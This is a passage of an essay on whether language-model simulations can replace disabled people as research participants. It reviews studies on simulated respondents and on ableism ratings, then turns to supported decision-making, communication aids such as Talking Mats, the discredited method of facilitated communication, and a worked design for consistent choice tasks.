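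Argyle and colleagues made the early case for demographic prompts in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3, a 2020 model, descriptions of thousands of real survey participants and found that its answers resembled those of the matching groups closely enough to be useful. They called the results "silicon samples".

A year later, Park and colleagues made digital twins of 1,052 Americans. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), an AI interviewer questioned each person for two hours, and the researchers put the whole transcript into the prompt. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, the twins scored 0.83, while simulations given only demographic details scored 0.74. To allow for people's inconsistency, each score is the rate at which a simulation matches people's answers divided by the rate at which people repeat their own. If a woman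 repeats her answers 80% of the time, a twin that scores 0.83 matches them about 66% of the time.

Personal detail clearly helped, but everyone in the study had been able to talk to an AI interviewer for two hours, and Derek could not have supplied a transcript of such an interview.

### Text about people and text by people

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that models learn about many groups from what outsiders write about them. Online text rarely identifies its author. A blind woman who reviews a kettle doesn't usually mention that she is blind, and a text that contains the words "blind woman" may well be by somebody else. A model asked to answer as a blind woman will therefore tend to draw on text about blind women rather than text by them.

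To test this, Wang and colleagues ran studies with 3,200 people, covering 16 identities. Some answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then gave the same questions to four models from 2023, including GPT-4, and checked which set of human answers the models' answers were closer to.

People with impaired vision were among the groups that the models portrayed worst. On a question about the group's own experience, the researchers made 24 comparisons, using six measures of similarity for each model. In 18 of them, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what members of the group wrote. On questions where identity was merely relevant, such as immigration policy, the same was true in 27 of 48. One model, answering as a person with impaired vision, began by writing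 that it "may not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", although most sighted people haven't observed them either.

The problem extended beyond marginalized people. On the question about people's own experience, the models portrayed white people the way outsiders would in 23 of 24 comparisons, perhaps because white people seldom mention being white. But Wang and colleagues think the harm is greater for groups that others have historically spoken for. They compare using models as stand-ins to research in which blindfolded sighted people took the place of blind participants.

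They also argue that models make a group's members seem more alike than they are, because training rewards a model for producing the most likely words. That can't be the whole explanation. If 70% of a group's writing supports one view and 30% supports another, a model that has learned to predict the text perfectly should produce both views in those proportions. In practice, though, Zhang and colleagues compared chatbots' replies with people's preferences and found that the replies vary too little.

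A third objection is that anyone who prompts a model with a person's identity assumes that identity explains the person's answer. An engineer who types "answer as a man with an intellectual disability" has decided that Derek's disability affects his view of the drum kit more than his love of drumming does.

Wang and colleagues found two partial remedies. Giving the model a name that suggests an identity, instead of stating the identity, often brought its answers closer to those of people in the group. Making the model's output more random increased the variety of its answers.

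### How many people is a simulation worth?

Models have improved a lot since 2023. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, by asking each to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer to a survey question. It then calculated how many randomly chosen people you would have to survey to get an equally accurate estimate.

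The calculation starts from the sampling error of a small survey. Suppose 60% of people like Derek prefer Reply B and 40% prefer Reply A. Multiplying each share by one minus itself and adding the results gives a variance of 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. A random sample of *n* people has an average squared error of 0.48/*n*, added up over both options. If *V* is the average variance over many questions and *G* is the model's average squared error, the model is as accurate as a random sample of *V*/*G* people.

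On older surveys, the best model's estimates were as accurate as a random sample of 23 people. On new polls from October and November 2026, which no model could have seen in training, the best result matched a sample of 49. A model as accurate as 23 people would typically be wrong by about ten percentage points in estimating the split over the drum kit.

Most of the new polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better. On surveys such as Afrobarometer, which cover populations with less of a presence online, even the best model was only as accurate as a survey of 13 to 17 people. Nobody has measured how accurate models are for people with intellectual disabilities, but they probably write little of what is online too. A model as accurate as a survey of 15 people would typically be wrong by about 13 percentage points, enough to make a 60% preference for B look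 like a minority view.

Running more simulations barely helps, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Panels of 16 simulated individuals did not consistently beat a single direct estimate. Combining all 16 models was as informative as asking 25 people, compared with 23 for the best model alone. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time, so agreement among simulations is weak evidence that they reflect a person's actual views.

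Language models predict a subgroup's views much better when they are given real survey results for the whole population. Without those results, the best model Bang and colleagues tested was as accurate as surveying 27 members of the subgroup. With them, it was as accurate as surveying 163. Most of the improvement came from simple arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts that 45% of all adults and 65% of people with intellectual disabilities prefer Reply B, but a real survey finds that 30% of all adults do. The developer can keep the predicted gap of 20 points and estimate 50% for the subgroup. This works if the model's errors are similar for both populations.

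That is an advance, and a developer with a good national survey could use it. But Bang and colleagues tested groups based on demographics, voting, ideology and party, and they don't mention disability. The method also depends on the model predicting the gap correctly. If the model has wrongly learned from outsiders that disabled people want more protection than everyone else, an accurate national result will not correct the mistake.

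The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, also tested digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable about some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Wang and colleagues would have predicted much the same errors.

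More personal data improves some predictions. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) tested digital twins of people, made with GPT-5 mini. Twins based on fuller personal information predicted people's ratings of advertising better than twins based on demographics. But their open-ended answers were no closer to what people had written, and the twins' reasoning was more deliberate than that of the people they copied. A twin of Derek might likewise give careful reasons for a choice he made quickly and emotionally.

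Opinions may also be easier to simulate than behaviour. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 with 3,431 people who had shown where they would click on a web page or app to complete a task. In the main comparison, the models' pattern of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of tasks, and neither detailed descriptions of the users nor step-by-step reasoning fixed this. All three researchers work for a company that sells testing with real users, so they have a financial interest in the result. Still, a developer who wants to know how people will use a page or app should observe real users.

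Another problem is that a developer who asks a model to invent a varied panel of participants could get one that reflects the model's prejudices. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of answers to a personality test and had them describe a person to match each set. About 99% of the people GPT-4o invented were white. When the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for "psychoticism", a trait associated with hostility and nonconformity, the share who were LGBTQ+ rose from 30% to 94%.

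### Which comments are insulting?

Research on disability has mostly tested whether models recognize ableism (prejudice or discrimination against disabled people). For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. They asked 130 disabled Americans, 60 non-disabled Americans and four language models to rate how toxic and how ableist the comments were. They also tested three toxicity classifiers, programs that websites use to flag abuse. The table gives the average ratings of the ableist comments on a ten-point scale.

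| Rater | Toxicity | Ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 |
| Toxicity classifiers | 3.34 to 4.03 | Not rated |

The classifiers missed most of the harm that disabled people saw, whether one uses the average toxicity rating of 2.46 in the paper's text or the three figures in its table, which don't match that average. The language models did much better. On toxicity, three of the four came closer to disabled people's average rating than non-disabled people did.

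Averages can hide errors about individual comments, as they did with the brothers' ratings in the previous section. Disabled people rated the comment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Gemini had the least accurate average of the four models, but its ranking of the comments was the closest to disabled people's, with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4.

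Disabled participants also read some of the models' explanations, and many found them vague or judgmental. One comment claimed that blind people can't have migraines triggered by light. Claude objected that the comment treated disabilities as "mutually exclusive or monolithic", while a disabled participant pointed out that many blind people have some sight.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the models because only the human raters had definitions of toxicity and ableism. The models are also old, from 2024. The people came from an online survey panel, and all reported native fluency in English. Some had learning disabilities such as dyslexia, but someone who reads as little as Derek could not have done the task.

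*Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) used newer versions of some of the models, and they made the opposite mistake. The study compared four American and four Indian models with 130 disabled Americans and 45 disabled Indians on a subset of the same comments. American participants gave the ableist comments an average of 6.47 for ableism, and Indian participants gave them 6.97. The American models' averages ran from 7.61 to 9.32, and the Indian models' from 4.01 to 7.04. Gemini, the most lenient language model in the earlier study, was now the harshest.

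Disabled people in the two countries also disagreed with each other. The comment "It's amazing how positive you are!" scored 5.28 among the Americans and 1.63 among the Indians. Many of the Americans found comments like it patronizing, while the Indians generally took them as encouragement. A developer who asks a model to answer as "a disabled person" gets one view on a question that real disabled people disagree about.

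Mentioning India in the prompt made no significant difference to most models' ratings. The exception was Nanda, an Indian model, whose average ableism rating fell from 7.04 to 6.71, further from the Indian participants' average. Translating the comments into Hindi made a larger difference. Indian participants rated them much the same in both languages, but the American models were generally more lenient in Hindi. Their average toxicity rating for "What is wrong with you?" fell from 8.32 in English to 3.17 in Hindi.

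### Grateful for the journey

Speaking as a disabled person is a different task from rating a comment. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people with 1,080 social media posts that three models wrote as people with autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression or an unspecified disability. A program that scores the emotional tone of words classed between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive, but 53% of the real posts as negative. The simulated posts were more often about personal journeys, community and gratitude, while the real posts were more often about jobs, pain, school and doctors.

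Some of the gap comes from the method. The prompts asked for a post introducing the writer, which invites cheerfulness, while people often go to a forum because something has gone wrong. About one in six of the real posts came from a forum about depression. But this doesn't explain why a second program found no sign of depression in any of the 60 posts that GPT-4o mini wrote as a person with depression.

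The three models were small or old, and newer ones may be less consistently upbeat. Simulations can also be too negative. Bombieri and colleagues describe another study in which models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, filled in questionnaires as disabled people. Their answers followed stereotypes of low education, low income and dissatisfaction with life. Adding a constant would have corrected the sisters' ratings in the previous section, but it won't help if simulated people are too positive in posts and too negative on questionnaires.

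### When disabled readers preferred the AI

In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026) report a much better result for a language model. They had GPT-4o write seven short stories, each about a person with a different kind of disability doing a job or task. Then 110 disabled people marked the phrases they found ableist, explained why and rewrote them. The researchers merged these answers into one human annotation for each story, and had GPT-4o annotate the same stories. Another step had 106 disabled people each judge both annotations of a story about a disability they had.

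On average, readers agreed with both versions 72.3% of the time. When asked which they preferred, 43.9% chose the AI version, 23.4% chose the human one and the rest had no preference. Readers thought both versions came from AI, so their choices can't reflect loyalty to the human version or suspicion of the AI one. They liked the AI version's clarity and consistency, but credited the human version with more emotional depth and a better grasp of disability culture.

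Smith and colleagues also have a good argument for using AI in this way. It is unfair to expect disabled people to keep correcting everyone else's language, even if they are paid, and there are too few of them to do it. Derek could benefit if a model pointed out a condescending sentence to the housing officer finishing his assessment late on a Friday.

The result is weaker evidence for using simulated participants. GPT-4o worked as an editor, and Smith and colleagues deliberately didn't ask it to answer as a disabled person. Readers can also approve of a sensible correction they would never have thought of, so their approval doesn't show that the model can predict what they would say unprompted. Their approval is even weaker evidence about problems that neither version mentioned.

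The human version was also at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues told the annotators to write like a spell checker and leave out personal examples, which removed much of what people with experience could add. GPT-4o then drafted summaries of their explanations and corrections, and the researchers edited the summaries to restore the original wording. Some readers complained that the human version was wordy and that its corrections didn't match its explanations, which are common faults in a text that combines several people's views.

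All the annotators and readers had at least a bachelor's degree and some training or coursework in diversity or disability. People who have studied guides to inclusive language may well agree with a model that probably learned from the same guides. One of the seven stories was about intellectual or learning disability, but given those entry requirements, few of its readers probably had much in common with Derek.

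### Patients who cannot answer

The case for prediction is stronger in medicine, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient what he wants. Shalowitz and colleagues found that a crude rule based on most Americans' preferences predicts patients' treatment choices about as well as their relatives do. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed building on this with a "patient preference predictor", which would use a large survey to estimate, from facts such as a patient's age and sex, which treatment he would most likely choose. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and past medical decisions.

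A predictor might be at least as accurate as a relative about what a patient would want. Its estimate wouldn't be swayed by the prospect of an inheritance or by a relative's own fear of hospitals. It could also ease the burden on relatives, who may wonder for years whether they chose correctly. They wouldn't have to follow the estimate. A daughter could weigh it alongside what her father had told her.

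Critics object that respecting a patient means more than choosing the treatment he would probably have chosen. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood has a reason, and a program that correctly predicts the refusal from his age and postcode hasn't taken that reason into account. A personalized predictor partly answers this objection, because it starts from what the patient wrote. But it needs private messages that he may never have wanted his doctors to use, and his values may have changed since he wrote them.

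Accuracy can mislead here too. In the stroke study in the previous section, a predictor that always answered "yes" to the clot-dissolving drug would have been right 97.5% of the time, but relying on it would have overruled everyone who would have refused the drug. A family that knew how accurate the predictor was might find it hard to dispute its answer.

The danger is greater for disabled patients. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers would reproduce their ideas about disability, and the disability paradox suggests that healthy people often think disability is worse than it is. A hospital that relied on the predictor could withhold treatment from someone who wanted to live.

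The argument from necessity doesn't apply to Derek. He is awake, and it won't harm him if the developer takes another month to find someone who can show him the two replies in symbols. Pablo, who can't say why he is hitting his head, is more like the unconscious patient. But a predictor needs data from similar people who have answered the questions, and people like Pablo are largely missing from surveys. A personalized model would also have little of his own writing to learn from.

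### Before the real people arrive

Wang and colleagues accept simulation in pilot studies, where it supplements real participants. Researchers can use a model to find confusing wording in a draft questionnaire, such as "Do not mention Senegal" on a scale with negative numbers. They can also use it to generate a fifth reply when the first four all send Derek to his carer. Mistakes at this stage do little harm because the people who take part later can still reject poor suggestions.

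They also see a case for simulation when taking part would expose people to distressing material. Having a model sort thousands of abusive comments first would spare disabled people from reading them all, though some would still need to check the subtler ones, where models have done worst. A further exception, for studies that would otherwise cost too much, is harder to limit, because including people like Derek will nearly always cost more than leaving them out.

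Simulation can also help designers without standing in for anyone. *NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to break a task, such as booking a hotel, into steps with estimated demands on reading and memory. The designer corrects this description, and fixed rules then calculate where a person with less stable attention or slower reading might struggle. In one example, the tool estimated that a task would take 373 seconds for a generic user and 399 with settings based on research into ADHD. Beckefeld and Detjen stress that these numbers don't predict what anyone with ADHD would do. Designers can use them to see the consequences of their own assumptions, then test those assumptions with real users.

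Bang and colleagues advise researchers to keep full human samples for populations with little presence online and for single questions with high stakes. The question of how a chatbot should talk to people with intellectual disabilities about their own money plausibly meets both conditions. The Pew Research Center goes further and considers asking real people a core principle of polling, even though it accepts that AI may come to imitate their answers more accurately. Derek could object to a perfect simulation for the same reason he could object to his sister's perfect questionnaire.

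Developers who do use simulated answers should label them. *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026), from the American pollsters' association AAPOR, proposes a framework for disclosing AI's role in surveys. If a developer can't reach anyone who communicates with symbols, it should report that group as missing. Simulated answers would hide the gap, much as weighting did in Anthropic's survey, and give the next team less reason to look for people like Derek.

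## How can people who communicate or reason differently answer for themselves?

A developer that has to list people like Derek as missing could also interview them. Many people with intellectual disabilities can answer questions in an ordinary interview. *Responsiveness to self-report interview questions by adults with intellectual and developmental disability* (2015) analysed interviews with 11,391 American adults who used disability services, using questions that nobody else could answer for them. According to the interviewers, 62.1% answered the questions, understood them and responded consistently. Most people answered nearly everything or hardly anything. Those with milder disabilities and those who communicated mainly by speaking were more likely to answer.

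An interview like that would probably miss Derek, who mostly points to symbols. Some of the other 38% might have answered if the interviewer had brought pictures, come back another day, or let a friend sit in.

### The right to decide with help

Article 12 of the UN disability convention entitles disabled people to equal recognition before the law. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014), which interprets the article, distinguishes mental capacity from legal capacity, which governments often conflate. Mental capacity is skill at making decisions, which varies between people and with the situation. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and act on them, for example by opening a bank account. The Committee holds that everyone has legal capacity, however poor their decision-making skills. Someone who can't follow a bank's leaflet should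 therefore get a clearer leaflet and some help, and should still make the decision.

That help, called supported decision-making, can come from a trusted friend, another disabled person, an interpreter, or a statement that someone writes in advance for a time when they may be unable to communicate. Derek can refuse support or change his supporter whenever he likes. Other people must also have a way to challenge a supporter they think is ignoring his wishes.

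The Committee wants governments to abolish the alternative, which is to let a guardian or other substitute decide for the person. It defines such systems by three features: the law removes someone's legal capacity, even for one decision; somebody else can appoint the substitute against the person's will; and the substitute decides based on the person's supposed best interests. The Committee says that offering support while keeping guardianship isn't enough. A compilation by the International Disability Alliance (2025) shows that it was still telling governments this last year, including North Korea's.

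Many governments let others make some decisions for people who lack capacity. England does this through the Mental Capacity Act, under which the person's best interests guide the decision, as *Questioning the answer* (Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues, 2010) explains in its study of planning meetings for young people leaving special schools. An AI developer doesn't have to settle whether governments should allow this. The usual reason for overruling someone is that a bad decision could hurt them, and people can't come to much harm by saying which chatbot reply they prefer.

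### When nobody can tell what someone wants

When a person's wishes remain unclear after a great deal of effort, the Committee asks for the "best interpretation of will and preferences" in place of a judgment about best interests. Suppose a woman who doesn't use words or symbols has some money for a holiday. A judgment about her best interests might lead to a quiet week near a good hospital, but if she laughs whenever anyone takes her near water, the best interpretation of her preferences might be a noisy week by the sea.

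Critics suspect that this standard lets substitute judgment continue under a nicer-sounding name. Skowron (2019) sets out several of their objections in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*. Ward warned in 2011 of decisions that reflect a supporter's values while "masquerading as the supported decision of the adult." Series doubted that coercing people because someone claims to know their true will better than they do was any improvement on coercing them in their best interests. Donnelly objected that the standard assumes knowledge that nobody may have. Defenders reply that even when a particular preference can't be known, people who know someone well still understand something of their values and beliefs.

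The critics have a point. When a guardian picks the quiet week, everyone at least knows that the guardian made the decision. If a supporter picks it and reports it as the woman's own choice, nobody will think to question it.

Skowron thinks both sides treat interpretation too much as the discovery of a preference that already exists. In one of his examples, a man asks a friend what he wants to eat, and the friend isn't sure. The man remarks that they haven't had fish for a long time, and the friend decides that fish would be perfect. The conversation gave him a preference he didn't have before. That seems harmless, but a controlling carer can also change what someone wants, by asking "are you really sure?" only when the person tries to do something independently. Skowron therefore wants to judge how the supporter reached her interpretation as well as whether it is right.

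This also applies when developers collect people's values. Derek's choice between two replies will depend partly on how his supporter presents them, and training won't make her neutral. But with his permission, a developer could film the session and check whether she asked "are you sure?" only after he chose Reply B.

### If in doubt, say yes

Even without a supporter present, an interviewer can lead someone to give answers that aren't their own. In 1981 Sigelman and colleagues described acquiescence, a tendency to say yes whatever the question, in people with intellectual disabilities. A man might agree that he is usually happy and, a minute later, that he is usually sad. According to Pilnick and colleagues, many researchers came to see acquiescence as a characteristic of people with intellectual disabilities, which gave them a reason to ask someone else.

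Mark Rapley later studied recordings of people answering standard questionnaires, and Pilnick and colleagues describe one of his examples. A woman called Anne answered a question with "no", but the interviewer needed "never", "sometimes" or "usually" for his form. He asked "never?" and then offered "sometimes", and Anne stuck to her answer both times. She changed it to one of the options on the form only when he added "or usually". A researcher who saw only the form might have called her suggestible, but she had given a good answer and worked out that the interviewer wouldn't accept it. Rapley called this "pseudo acquiescence".

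In *Evaluating Acquiescence to Yes–No Questions in Fear Assessment*, Ramirez compared children with and without intellectual disabilities and found no significant difference in how much they acquiesced. One study of children's fears isn't enough to draw conclusions about adults, and *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability*, a 2024 review, still describes such biases as common. The review also lists choosing the last option mentioned and saying no to everything.

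*A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* cites research showing that people are more likely to give a biased answer when a question demands more thought. Negative wording, abstract ideas, and questions about time or frequency are especially difficult. An interviewer can therefore reduce acquiescence, the tendency to say "yes" whatever the question, by asking easier questions. Replacing "Do you like being told to ask your carer?" with a choice between two concrete replies also means that "yes" no longer answers the question. The person can still pick whichever reply came last, so the interviewer needs to ask again with the replies in the opposite order.

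Abstract questions can be hard to answer even for people who have plenty to say. The US National Center for Health Statistics asked ten adults with intellectual disabilities, "Do you have difficulty learning things?" Four answered neither yes nor no (MacFadyen and Wilmot, 2024, *Findings from a Cognitive Interview Study with Adults with Intellectual Disability*). They said it depended on what they were learning, which is true of everyone. An ordinary survey would have recorded these four answers as missing, even though most of the four could then talk about things they had found hard.

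A definite answer can also be wrong. In the centre's larger study, *Findings from a Cognitive Interview Study of Survey Questions Administered with Adults* (Wilmot and MacFadyen, 2024), one man's answer indicated that his difficulties hadn't begun before he was 22, but later in the conversation he said they had begun when he was a baby.

### Mats, photographs and drumsticks

The simplest adaptation is easy-read text, which uses short sentences and common words, often with a picture beside each point. It helps people who can read a little. But *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability* reports that in secure forensic services, where most patients have mild intellectual disabilities, average literacy is about that of a six- or seven-year-old. Many people will need someone to read the text aloud.

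Talking Mats, developed at the University of Stirling, relies mainly on pictures. An interviewer lays out a mat with a visual scale along the top, perhaps running from a happy face to an unhappy one. The person places pictures of things such as cooking or visitors, one at a time, under the part of the scale that matches how they feel about each. *Alternative and Augmentative Communication Technologies for Supporting Adults With Mild Intellectual Disabilities* points out that the method also suits people who find it hard to talk to someone in authority, since they can look at the mat instead of at that person.

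There is some evidence that communication tools help people with dementia express their views. In *Methods and approaches to facilitate inclusion of the views, perspectives and preferences*, Collins, Martyr and colleagues (2023) reviewed such tools for people with moderate to severe dementia and found only seven studies, with 177 participants. In one, 31 people discussed their activities and surroundings in an open conversation, in a structured one and with Talking Mats, a tool that uses picture symbols. Researchers rated videos of all three for how well the person seemed to understand, how engaged they were, and how well the interviewer understood them. People with moderate dementia communicated better with the mats than in the structured conversation.

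*Talking Mats and self-perceived involvement for service recipients with dementia* (Bångsbo, Dunér and Olsson, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 101 people to discuss their home care either with the mats or in the usual way, and found no difference between the groups. Both groups said they felt very involved and satisfied, which left little room for the mats to improve their scores. The same staff also ran both kinds of conversation, and some had used the mats only once.

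More importantly for a developer, the trial measured how involved people felt, not whether staff learned more about what they wanted. People can feel more involved without staff learning more. *Shared decision-making for people living with dementia in extended care settings* describes an earlier study of the mats with 18 people with dementia and their carers. Satisfaction improved, but the carers felt more involved than the people with dementia did.

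Other tools help with only part of the task. In a study that Collins and colleagues reviewed, 21 women with severe dementia answered questions about their preferences twice, a week apart, once with captioned photographs and once without. The photographs affected how often the women asked for clarification but didn't make their preferences more consistent. In another study, personalized picture boards made no clear difference to ordinary conversations. In a follow-up study, the boards helped people use more of the expected words after researchers had prompted them with those words.

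Practitioners interviewed for *Methods and approaches for enhancing communication with people with moderate-to-severe dementia* consistently recommended photographs, symbols and real objects for drawing out opinions. Derek might understand what the conversation is about faster from a drumstick on the table than from any symbol. *Adults with intellectual disabilities’ satisfaction regarding their hospitalization*, a Swiss study, found that breaks and the presence of a caregiver helped people finish a questionnaire.

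Electronic communication devices, which speak a word or phrase when someone presses a symbol, let people answer without an interpreter. But users can only choose from the symbols that somebody has loaded. If a tablet has "happy", "sad" and "more" but nothing for "bossy", a person who finds an AI's reply bossy may have to press "sad" instead.

In all these methods, the developer has already chosen the subject. In photovoice, participants photograph their own lives and then talk about the pictures, so they can raise things that nobody thought to ask about. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* lists participatory photography among the methods that make it easier for people with intellectual disabilities to answer. Derek might photograph the locked kitchen cupboard, or the chair where he waits while his sister talks to the bank. A developer could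 ask him why he took each picture and then write test conversations about both.

A small ballot shows why this effort can matter. Collins and colleagues report that a researcher asked residents with advanced dementia, and the staff who cared for them, which colour they preferred. The residents gave blue 10 votes and mauve 3.75, while the staff gave blue 1 and mauve 8.5. The study was weak by the reviewers' standards, but the residents clearly made a choice, and the staff's preferences would have been a poor guide to it. The combined vote put mauve ahead by 12.25 to 11, even though the residents had cast 13.75 votes and the staff 9.5.

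### Let them redesign the questions

People with intellectual disabilities can also help write the questions. In the Dutch study *Self-reported measures in health research for people with intellectual disabilities*, Vlot-van Anrooij, Tobi and colleagues (2018) worked with five co-researchers who had intellectual disabilities. The co-researchers asked for short sentences, a large font, one subject per screen and no scrolling. They also wanted respondents to know they could skip a question or ask for help.

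One of their suggestions turned out badly. A standard questionnaire asked how many hours people spent sitting and gave a list of possible answers. The co-researchers proposed an empty box instead, so that people could use their own words. When 40 adults with mild intellectual disabilities tried it, some wrote "sometimes" or "before bedtime". One wrote "coffee" when asked about sitting while eating and drinking. The researchers could work out a daily total for only 16 people, and one of those totals was more than 24 hours.

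Questions about physical activity worked much better. People chose "never", "sometimes", "often" or "always", then ticked the days of the week. At most one person in 40 didn't choose a word. When 15 people answered again after two weeks, their answers about days were substantially reliable for seven of the 11 activities. After discussing the results, the co-researchers recommended the same format for the questions about sitting. This format is less precise, since "often" could mean one hour or five, but most people can answer it.

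The episode, including the co-researchers' initial mistake, is a good argument for involving them. They couldn't know from having a disability, or from a degree, which format would work for 40 other people. They had to try one and then change their minds. Verma, Barbareschi and colleagues (2026), in *Disability, Differences, and Diversity*, complain that technology researchers still often treat disabled people as testers rather than co-designers. If the Dutch co-researchers had only been testers, they could have reported that a question was confusing but wouldn't have had a say in what replaced it.

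Of the 40 respondents, 31 had help from somebody else. Some of them would probably not have answered without it. The help also makes the results harder to interpret, because a helper who remembers what a respondent said two weeks ago can make the respondent's answers look more reliable than they are.

### Who was typing?

Facilitated communication began with the same good intentions but became the worst failure of assisted communication. A helper, called a facilitator, supports a disabled person's hand or arm while they type. The technique spread from Australia to the United States around 1990. People who had never spoken seemed to produce fluent sentences, and parents believed they were hearing from their children for the first time, but some of the messages accused those parents of sexual abuse.

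*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014) says the method's validity "stands or falls" on who is writing. Researchers could test this by controlling what the facilitator knew. For example, they might show the disabled person a picture of a key and the facilitator a picture of a cup, without letting either see the other's. If the disabled person was the author, the typed word should be "key", but in tests like this it tended to be "cup", matching the facilitator's picture.

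*Controlled Studies*, a page on a website run by critics of facilitated communication, concludes that tests in which facilitators didn't know the answers overwhelmingly showed that the facilitators had been controlling the typing. Independent reviews agree that the method doesn't work. *Facilitated communication since 1995* (2001) supported earlier reviews that had advised against using it, and rejected two newer studies that claimed success. Defenders call the tests dated, though Saloviita and colleagues examined another 11 cases in 2014. According to the critics, defenders have also refused to take part in new tests.

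Most facilitators were sincere. They moved the other person's hand without realizing it, much as people do with a Ouija board, and were often as touched by the messages as the parents were. So neither their sincerity nor their years of experience with the person could show who wrote the messages. This harmed the disabled people in two ways, because others acted on words that weren't theirs and had no reason to look for a method they could use.

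The rapid prompting method, a related technique, is popular but poorly supported. *Systematic Reviews*, from the same critics' website, describes a review that looked for studies good enough to show whether the method worked and found none. Some messages produced this way may still be genuine, but a developer has no grounds for trusting any one of them.

Derek can have support when he answers, but there should be some way to check that the answers are his. A supporter can explain the task, calm him down, hold the tablet steady and remind him what the symbols mean. At some point, though, he should make a choice that she can't steer, because she has moved away or doesn't know which answer is where. If his answers change completely whenever she can't steer them, the earlier ones may have been hers.

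### Four pairs, asked twice

In the drum kit example, a developer using the ordinary task would show Derek two long replies and ask which is better. The replies would probably differ in tone, length and detail as well as in whether they send him to his carer, so his choice would be hard to interpret even if he could read them.

The developer picks the difference it cares about and removes the rest. Reply A becomes "Ask your carer first." Reply B becomes "It costs £400. You will have £200 left." Each reply goes on a card with a symbol, next to a third card that means "neither". The question changes from which reply is better to "Which one do you want?" Three more pairs offer the same kind of choice about a takeaway, a bus trip to the coast and some cough medicine.

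Shortening the replies involves some judgment. Reply B originally asked whether the neighbours would mind, and the shortened version omits that question. Derek might have found it thoughtful or irritating. A co-researcher could point out the omission, and the developer could add a separate pair of replies about the neighbours.

After a break, Derek does all four pairs again with the first card moved to the end of the row. If the cards ran "ask", "cost", "neither" the first time, they now run "cost", "neither", "ask". This reverses the order of the two replies and puts every card in a different position. Someone who always picks from the same position would therefore choose a different card the second time, so his answers would never be consistent. If "neither" had stayed at the end, someone who always picked the last card would have looked consistent, and the developer would have concluded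 that he disliked every reply.

Someone who ignores "neither" and picks a reply at random has a one-in-two chance of choosing the same reply again, and a one-in-16 chance (½ × ½ × ½ × ½) of doing so on all four pairs. Someone who picks at random from all three cards has a one-in-81 chance of being consistent on all four pairs.

However, demanding four out of four would be a mistake. Suppose Derek has real preferences but repeats his choice on only 80% of pairs because he gets tired or distracted. He would be consistent on all four about 41% of the time, so the developer would wrongly reject him more often than not. More pairs would help, as the table shows. The table assumes that each pair is independent and that the random chooser never picks "neither".

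| Pass mark | Derek passes | A random chooser passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 pairs | 41% | 6% |
| 3 of 4 pairs | 82% | 31% |
| 6 of 8 pairs | 80% | 14% |

Eight pairs in one sitting would probably tire him, so the developer could spread them over two short sessions. The developer also shouldn't discard the answers of everyone who scores low. A low score shows that this version of the task didn't suit the person, and they might do better with real objects or on a different morning. Random choices also favour neither reply, so including them would, on average, narrow the gap between A and B without reversing it.

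Derek could give consistent answers without understanding them, by always choosing the card with a drum on it or the one his supporter glanced at. The pictures should be equally attractive. A tablet could shuffle the cards and read them to him through headphones while his supporter sits behind it, so she can encourage him without knowing which card he is about to press.

Derek may well choose "cost" for the drum kit, the takeaway and the bus, and "ask" for the cough medicine. A developer could learn more from that pattern than from a single verdict on two long replies, because it suggests when he thinks it is reasonable to be told to ask somebody.

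### People who cannot do the task

Some people with profound intellectual disabilities won't be able to use any of these methods. They may not recognize that a picture stands for a thing, so the main evidence of what they want is how they react, such as by smiling, tensing, turning their head or pushing something off the table. Someone who won't step on the scales, for example, fairly clearly doesn't want to be weighed. Pilnick and colleagues mention research by Finlay and colleagues, who filmed daily life with care staff and studied how people refused things such as routine weighing.

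A developer can learn from a person's reactions to things they can experience directly. It could play two synthetic voices to Pablo, the young man who wears a football helmet, on several days and see whether he moves closer or covers his ears. But his facial expressions won't show whether he thinks a chatbot should recommend residential care. Somebody has to answer questions like that by interpreting what they know of his life, and the developer should label the answer as an interpretation.

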